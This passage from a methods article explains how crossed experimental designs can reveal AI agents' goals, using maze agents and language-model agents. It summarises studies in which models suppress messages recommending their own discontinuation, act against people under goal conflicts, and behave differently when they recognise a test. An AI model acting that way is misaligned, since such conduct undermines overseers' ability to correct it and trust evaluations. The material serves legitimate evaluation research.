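In a 2×2 test, single cancellation is the only condition available. Eight of the 24 possible orders of four different rates satisfy it, including those that a conjunctive goal usually produces. Suppose the rates are 0.90 for the red star, 0.12 for the red disc, 0.11 for the blue star and 0.10 for the blue disc. Scoring red as 2, star as 1, and blue and disc as 0 gives totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are in the same order as the rates. The order is therefore compatible with pure addition, even though the agent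 goes to the red star far more often than to any other object.

With three levels of each feature, *double cancellation* also applies. The next table uses the numbers from an example by Loftus, relabelled as approach rates:

| | Blue | Magenta | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Star** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **Cross** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| **Disc** | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Changing blue to red adds 0.40 for stars, 0.20 for crosses and 0.30 for discs, so the features interact in probability. Every row rises from left to right and every column falls from top to bottom, so single cancellation holds. For double cancellation, take two comparisons from the table:

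star + magenta > cross + red (0.70 > 0.65)

cross + blue > disc + magenta (0.45 > 0.35)

Adding them gives

star + magenta + cross + blue > cross + red + disc + magenta

Cancelling "magenta" and "cross" leaves

star + blue > disc + red

The agent must therefore approach the blue star more often than the red disc, and it does (0.50 against 0.40). Scores that fit all nine rates do exist. For example, blue, magenta and red can have scores of 0, 2 and 3, and disc, cross and star scores of 0, 4 and 6:

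| | Blue (0) | Magenta (2) | Red (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Star (6)** | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| **Cross (4)** | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| **Disc (0)** | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The totals have the same order as the rates, including the tie between the blue star and the magenta cross, so the interaction in the rates is removable.

Loftus's other example changes only one number. The equivalent change here raises the rate for the red disc from 0.40 to 0.55. All the rows and columns keep their order, but the agent now approaches the red disc more often than the blue star. Double cancellation fails, so no colour and shape scores can be added to reproduce the order. An agent might behave like this if an earlier stage of training had rewarded it for reaching red discs.

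The method depends on the order of the rates, so it needs precise estimates of them. With 100 episodes per cell, the difference between 0.55 and 0.50 has a standard error of 0.07, so the violation could easily be due to chance. With 1,600 episodes per cell, the standard error falls to 0.018.

Larger tables allow more tests of double cancellation. Loftus counts one for every choice of three rows and three columns, which gives 4 × 20 = 80 for the four colours and six shapes in Brown and Young's mazes. Passing all 80 may still not be enough, because a theory that covers finite tables of every size needs an infinite series of cancellation conditions (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2002). It is simpler to use linear programming to search for scores that reproduce the observed order.

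A more serious weakness is that, for conjunctive goals, the method can miss a very strong preference for the exact object the agent trained on. If the red star already has the highest rate, extra attraction to that combination raises its rate without changing the order. The test can still reveal an unexpected liking for red discs. But only exact ties among the other cells would reveal the extra attraction to the red star, and noisy data can't establish exact ties.

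Choices between two objects provide more information, because they show how far apart the objects' values are. If colour and shape contribute additively to value, the agent should choose red over blue equally often among stars and among discs. This prediction assumes only that the choice depends on the difference in value, so testing it doesn't require log-odds. But if the agent rarely approaches discs, accidental contacts will pull the shares of red and blue discs towards one half and make the goal look conjunctive, so the experimenter has to correct for those contacts first.

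### Combinations that are hard to see or reach

A perceptual problem can produce even a crossover interaction. Suppose an agent pursues stars of any colour but can't distinguish a star from walls of the same colour:

| | Red walls | Blue walls |
|---|---|---|
| **Red star** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Blue star** | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The agent seems to pursue a star that contrasts with the room, and no change of scale will remove the pattern. An interaction can also appear because the agent can't see the objects in one cell. If an agent approaches every object it sees but can't see blue discs, its rate is 0.1 for blue discs and 0.9 for red discs, red stars and blue stars. An agent that accepts anything red or star-shaped has the same rates.

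Objects don't have to be completely invisible for this to matter. In Langosco and colleagues' mazes, shrinking the image erased about half of the lines but only a fifth of the gems. Suppose an agent pursues yellow objects of any shape and reaches them in 90% of episodes if it can see them and in 10% if it can't. It would approach yellow gems and yellow lines at these rates:

gem: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

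line: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

The rate is 0.1 for objects of any colour other than yellow. The colour effect is therefore 0.64 for gems and 0.40 for lines, so the agent seems to have a shape effect of 0.12 and an interaction of 0.12, although it does not respond to shape. Excluding the episodes with an erased object restores the rate to 0.9 for both yellow objects.

An agent may also see an object well but lose its skill. Among the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a white line, one had no colour preference but was much less capable with lines visible in only one colour channel. Another performed worse than a random agent when both lines in the maze were each visible in only one channel. If an experimenter crossed the red and green channels in tests with one line, such agents might reach a yellow line quickly but fail to reach a red or green one in time. A black line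 would be invisible against the black background. The agents would then appear to have a goal that requires both channels.

Experimenters can detect this problem from recorded episode lengths. If a random agent takes 96 steps on average to reach an object, as in these mazes, and its chance of success is the same at every step, it will reach the object within 20 steps in 19% of episodes and within 500 steps in more than 99%. Suppose an agent pursues every object except blue discs, and wanders at random when the object is a blue disc. With a limit of 20 steps, its approach rates are about 1, 1, 1 and 0.19, which gives an interaction of −0.41. With a limit of 500 steps, the interaction almost disappears. An experimenter who recorded when each contact happened can recalculate the rates for any shorter limit without running new episodes.

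The longer limit doesn't solve everything, because an agent that isn't interested in the object may also bump into it eventually. The controls described earlier, an invisible object in the same place and a red star added to the scene, help to find the cause of a low rate. In these mazes, a skilled agent would reach the red star in about 4 steps:

| Cause of the low rate | Contact compared with an invisible object | Steps to the added red star |
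|---|---|---|
| The agent isn't interested | about the same | about 4 |
| The agent can't see the object | the same | about 4 |
| The agent takes the object for a wall | lower | about 4, or a few more for a detour |
| The agent has lost its skill | higher or lower | many more than 4 |

The controls can't show whether an agent ignores an object because it has no interest in it or because it can't see it. Comparing the agent's input with and without the object can reveal that the object is invisible. But even if the inputs differ, the network may fail to use the difference, so it is also worth testing the same object against another background. If an agent ignores red discs on a dark floor but goes to them on a light one, its goal probably doesn't exclude discs.

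Avoidance is harder to interpret. An agent will touch blue stars less often than invisible objects if it has learned to stay away from them, but also if it takes them for walls. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter can put a blue star in a corridor that is the only route to a red star. An agent that is reluctant to touch the blue star may cross it, while one that takes it for a wall has no reason to try. The test requires that crossing the blue star not end the episode, and an agent that refuses to cross may still have a strong aversion.

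### Three populations with one average

Even with good visibility and intact skills, averages can mislead, as the earlier example of ten agents showed. The average rates in that example (0.9 for the red star, 0.5 for the red disc and the blue star, and 0.1 for the blue disc) can come from three very different populations:

| Population | Colour effects of the agents | Shape effects | Interactions |
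|---|---|---|---|
| All agents add both features | all 0.4 | all 0.4 | all 0 |
| Half pursue red objects, half pursue stars | 0.8 or 0 | 0 or 0.8 | all 0 |
| Half require both features, half accept either | all 0.4 | all 0.4 | +0.4 or −0.4 |

In the last population, half of the agents approach the red disc in 90% of episodes and the other half in 10%, which averages 50%. The same is true of the blue star. The positive and negative interactions cancel, so the average interaction is zero, although every agent has a large one. All the agents have the same two main effects, so the experimenter also needs to calculate each agent's interaction to detect this.

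Such differences are easy to detect with 100 episodes per cell, because the estimate of each agent's interaction then has a standard error of at most about 0.04 in these populations, far below the difference between −0.4 and +0.4. The number of agents matters more than the number of episodes. If each training run is equally likely to produce either type, three agents will all be of the same type a quarter of the time, while the chance with ten agents is 1 in 512. Since the random seed alone can change an agent's preferences, testing only one or two agents provides little evidence about the training method.

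Averaging agents' rates can hide an interaction in probability but can't create one, because the interaction of the average rates equals the average of the agents' interactions. In log-odds, the average rates can have an interaction that no agent has. Suppose a third of the agents pursue red objects, a third pursue stars and a third pursue neither. Their average rates are 0.63, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.10. No agent has an interaction on either scale, but the log-odds of these averages have an interaction of −0.28. An experimenter who uses log-odds should therefore convert each agent's rates to log-odds before averaging.

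### The order of the checks

Some of these problems invalidate the checks for others, so the order matters:

1. Compare the agent's input with and without the object in every cell, and make sure that each object is reachable. This requires no test episodes. It comes before any analysis of scale because a hidden object can produce a crossover interaction.
2. Measure accidental contact and navigation skill in every cell, using invisible objects, an added red star and the recorded episode lengths. If the agent has lost its skill in a cell, its rate there shouldn't enter the calculation.
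3. Calculate both main effects and the interaction for each agent, and look at how they vary. If the agents fall into groups, analyse the groups separately.
4. Correct the rates for accidental contact, then calculate the interaction in probability and in log-odds. If it is clearly larger than one of the main effects, no change of scale can remove it.
5. If the interaction is smaller than both main effects, or about equal to the smaller one, collect more data before attributing it to the goal. Matching by distance and comparing the two colours within each shape are the most useful tests for a conjunctive goal, while a 3×3 design is better for finding unexpected combinations.

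## Crossed designs for language-model agents

A language-model agent reads text and acts by writing text, some of which operates tools such as an email program. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning. Researchers have begun to run factorial tests on such agents. For example, *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran all 144 combinations of six factors on two coding agents. It measured the quality and cost of the work, not what the agents pursue.

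In tests of language-model agents, a feature may be a piece of text, such as an email announcing that the agent will be replaced or a line in its instructions, rather than pixels in a maze. Changing the text can amount to giving the agent an order, which isn't true of changing a star's colour in a maze. The confounds in training are also mostly unknown. An experimenter can count how often a red star stood at the right-hand wall during a maze agent's training, but not how often a language model's training text described a threatened AI resisting. The agent may also recognize the scene as a test, which can change its behaviour.

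### Twelve factors in eleven environments

The largest study of this kind is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It measures how 12 factors affect "unsanctioned" behaviour, in which a model acts on its own against norms or people's intentions. It calls the first six factors in the table strategic because they should matter to an agent that works out how best to reach a goal.

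| Factor | What varied | Values | Environments without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | whether the instructions state a goal | 2 | transcript review |
| Goal conflict | whether the agent's goal clashes with people's goals | 2 | spam filter, transcript review |
| Threat | replacement, another threat, or none | 3 | spam filter, all three Slack versions |
| Action oversight | whether a person will review the actions | 2 | both security versions |
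| Action efficacy | whether the unsanctioned act would achieve its purpose | 2 | – |
| Reasoning privacy | who can supposedly read the agent's reasoning | 8 | – |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | from encouraging creativity to forbidding deception | 5 | – |
| Independence instruction | from acting alone to deferring to people | 5 | – |
| Reasoning instruction | how to think before acting | 6 | – |
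| Filler richness | how much unrelated material there is | 2 | transcript review |
| Date | when the scene takes place | 8 | – |
| Reasoning tag | the label that marks the agent's reasoning | 8 | – |

The 11 environments are versions of six scenarios. In three environments, the agent handles workplace email. In another three, it chooses which Slack messages a chief executive sees. It could suppress a message that recommends, depending on the version, discontinuing the agent or cancelling its planned improvements or rollout. Two environments involve security reports, including one about an AI trying to copy itself out of the company. In the other three, the agent filters spam, drafts an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, or reviews transcripts for cheating by copies of itself.

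Crossing all the values would take 7,372,800 cells in each environment. The researchers instead drew each factor's value independently at random and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. They favoured values they expected to produce more unsanctioned behaviour, so 89% of runs had a stated goal and 75% had a goal conflict. Only about 3% had neither (0.11 × 0.25), so estimates for that combination are the least precise of the four.

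The first versions of the environments usually produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. This can create a false effect. If an experimenter revises a scene containing a threat until the agent misbehaves, and only then removes the threat, the rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat has no effect, because the experimenter selected the original scene for its high rate. The researchers reduced this risk by testing revisions on randomly drawn combinations and models.

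### How the regression handles missing factors

The analysis is a logistic regression, in which each factor adds to the log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour:

log-odds = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the factors in a run, and c₁ to c₁₂ turn them into numbers. When the researchers pooled models and environments, they gave each model-environment pair its own intercept b but used the same c values for all pairs. Suppose the rate starts at 5%, a goal conflict doubles the odds, and a threat multiplies them by 1.5. Under the formula, both together triple the odds, which raises the rate to about 14%.

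Where an environment lacks a factor, the researchers set that factor's coefficient to zero. The effect of the factor's fixed value in that environment is then aliased with b. In the Slack scenario, for instance, the message the agent might suppress already concerns the agent's own future, and the regression can't separate the effect of that from the effect of everything else about the scenario.

This is a reasonable way to handle a gap, because the environment then contributes nothing to the estimate for the missing factor. But it means the factors' averages cover different environments. The estimate for threat comes from seven environments and the estimate for action efficacy from all 11, so a difference between them could partly reflect which environments were included. Only the six environments that vary both goal conflict and threat can show how the two combine.

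### Which factors mattered

The largest effects came from stating a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling the model not to act against people's wishes, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. Of the clear effects that goal instructions or goal conflicts had within a single model and environment, 92% were increases in unsanctioned behaviour. Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour.

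Action efficacy had little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models aren't strongly driven by consequences, but they note that the scenes conveyed efficacy more subtly than conflict. A goal conflict could fill several paragraphs of messages, while the only sign that an action would be useless might be one calendar entry. Goal conflict may therefore have had a bigger effect only because it changed the input more, the same problem that arises with colour and shape changes in a maze.

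The goal-conflict result depends heavily on the chip-purchase environment, where not sending the user's email counts as unsanctioned. Anthropic's recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no conflict, but often asked the user for confirmation first when there was one. The researchers think this may be benign. After they removed this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

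One factor tested a suspected training confound. Some researchers believe that the tag "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING" appears so often in published alignment tests that models have learned to act differently when it is present. The tag had a small effect on the most capable quarter of the models. This kind of test only covers confounds that researchers already suspect, and nobody can list all the associations a language model has learned.

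### What the study leaves out about interactions

The regression has no interaction terms. Järviniemi and colleagues ran only one exploratory test of whether action efficacy matters more when the model has a stated goal, when nobody reviews its actions, or under particular reasoning instructions. They found no significant interactions. They argue that interactions are harder to estimate than main effects, are likely to average out across models and environments, and are probably smaller.

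Effects can average out across models and environments, which is a reason to analyse each separately. The hierarchy assumption, that interactions are small, can fail for language models as it does for conjunctive goals. *SameFact* (2026) crossed two framings with two sets of choices and measured the sensitivity of each model's first action. For the Mistral model, the main effects were 10.9 points for framing and −4.3 for the choice set. The interaction was larger, at 14.0 points (half the published figure, to match the definition used for the mazes).

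The propensity data are also consistent with sizeable interactions. For a few pairs of model and environment, the researchers ran some combinations of settings 30 times to estimate the maximum share of the behaviour that the settings could predict. A regression with extra features specific to each environment captured roughly half of that maximum on average, and the 12-factor regression often captured much less. The rest presumably comes from interactions or from details that neither regression includes, though these estimates are rough.

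Goal instruction and goal conflict are an obvious pair to examine. The study defines goal conflict as a conflict between the agent's assigned goal and people's goals, so the conflict should matter more when the agent has been assigned a goal. Nine environments vary both factors, and the researchers have published their transcripts.

### Price, rating and persuasion in an online shop

Web-shopping agents allow a test closer to the two-object choices in mazes. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes software that alters web pages before an agent sees them. The agent had two product pages open and was told to put the "best product" in the cart. The products differed in price, customer rating and the order in which the agent viewed them. The software could also add one of ten "nudges", such as a line calling the product a best seller. For each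 model, the researchers crossed the ten nudges with 50 pairs of products and three conditions (no nudge, first product nudged, second product nudged), for 1,500 trials.

They ran the experiment again with new pairs that had equal ratings, and a third time with those pairs showing equal prices as well. Their main analysis is a linear regression of whether the agent chose a product on whether it was cheaper, higher rated, nudged or viewed first, with interactions and a separate intercept for each trial. A logistic version gave similar effects (a correlation of about 0.93). These are results for five of the 17 models and for 30 people, in percentage points:

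| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Cheaper, ratings equal | Nudged | Nudged, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
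| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | 9.9 | – |

In a choice between two products, an effect of 60 points means a split of about 80 to 20. When both pages showed the same price, the product that had been cheaper lost its advantage, so the models evidently responded to the displayed price and not to some other feature of cheap products.

Price affected most models' choices much more when ratings were equal. Cherep and colleagues suggest that the models follow a hierarchy, with rating first and price as a fallback. But a model that adds up the two advantages would behave similarly. Suppose a better rating adds 4 to the log-odds of choosing a product and a lower price adds 2. With equal ratings, the model chooses a product 12% of the time when it costs more and 88% when it costs less, a difference of 76 points. With unequal ratings, it chooses the higher-rated product 88% of the time when that product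 costs more and 99.8% when it costs less, a difference of 12 points.

Pairs that differ in both price and rating can't reveal an interaction between the two, because the interaction cancels, as it does in the conflict test with a red disc and a blue star. Widening the price gap could show whether the hierarchy is strict, just as moving the red disc further away could in a maze. Cherep and colleagues tested larger gaps, but they varied price while ratings were roughly constant and rating while prices were comparable, so their data don't show how large a difference in one outweighs a given difference in the other.

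### When the model recognizes the test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models transcripts of evaluations and of real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models ranked them correctly with a probability of 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. A model that can sort finished transcripts on request may still not recognize a test while working on it. Counting the cases in which a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognizes a test, because it may do so without saying so.

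As Li and colleagues explain, recognition can push results either way. A model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In a crossed test it can also create an interaction. Suppose goal conflict and threat each raise the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by 0.2, and a scene with both is so dramatic that the model recognizes the test in 60% of runs:

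| Effect of recognition | Neither | Conflict only | Threat only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always behaves well | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.15 |
| Always plays along | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.15 |

Järviniemi and colleagues found that how often models recognize a test varies with the scene. Claude Opus 4.5 voiced at least a suspicion that it was being tested in 69% of the runs they checked in one email environment and 6% in the chip-purchase environment. For the Claude 4.5 models, a goal conflict changed the odds of such remarks by a factor of up to two, and oversight and efficacy had comparable effects. The scoring can also misclassify a model that recognizes the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 once refused to take part in what it called a test, so it didn't report the security incident, and the run counted as unsanctioned.

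### Comparison with the maze tests

| | Mazes | Propensity study | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the features confounded in training? | known from the training mazes | unknown | unknown |
| Does the measure separate wanting from ability? | partly, with chance baselines and step counts | only in part | only in part |
| Were combinations crossed within one environment? | yes, for colour and shape | sampled within each, with gaps; analysed without interactions | nudges yes; price and rating came with the products |

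Brown and Young knew exactly which goals their agents had trained on, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the shopping agents' training. Good ratings, expert praise and high sales probably go together in much of the text those agents trained on, but this is a guess, and it doesn't show which of the three the training rewarded.

Lack of ability could explain some results in both language-model studies. In the transcript review, many models failed to read all the transcripts, so they could recommend deployment without having seen the cheating. Llama 3.3 70B recommended deployment in 7,107 of 7,118 runs. Similarly, GPT-4.1 Nano's strong preference for the first product it viewed could be a failure to compare the two. Comparing rates between settings helps because a constant lack of skill affects both equally, but some factors also change the difficulty. More filler, for instance, can mean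 six false security alerts to check instead of two. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tests agents both with and without explicit goals and hints, to separate willingness to scheme from the ability to do it.

These studies show which circumstances change what a model does. To attribute the change to a goal learned in training, researchers must rule out that the model is following instructions. An agent told to find the "best product" may choose the higher-rated one because it takes ratings as evidence of quality. When Cherep and colleagues told six models in a single sentence that the user doesn't trust experts, the nudges toward recommended products lost almost all their effect.

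The propensity study could support a similar check. Its eight stated goals include opposites such as individualism and collectivism. A model that merely follows instructions should serve both equally, while a model with a leaning of its own should go further for one. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models from the same family responded similarly to the eight goals, but otherwise considered the results hard to interpret. Even a clear difference might arise because the model recognized the test. To check for that, an experimenter could have the same model classify transcripts from every cell as tests or real use, and distrust any interaction that follows the pattern of its answers.
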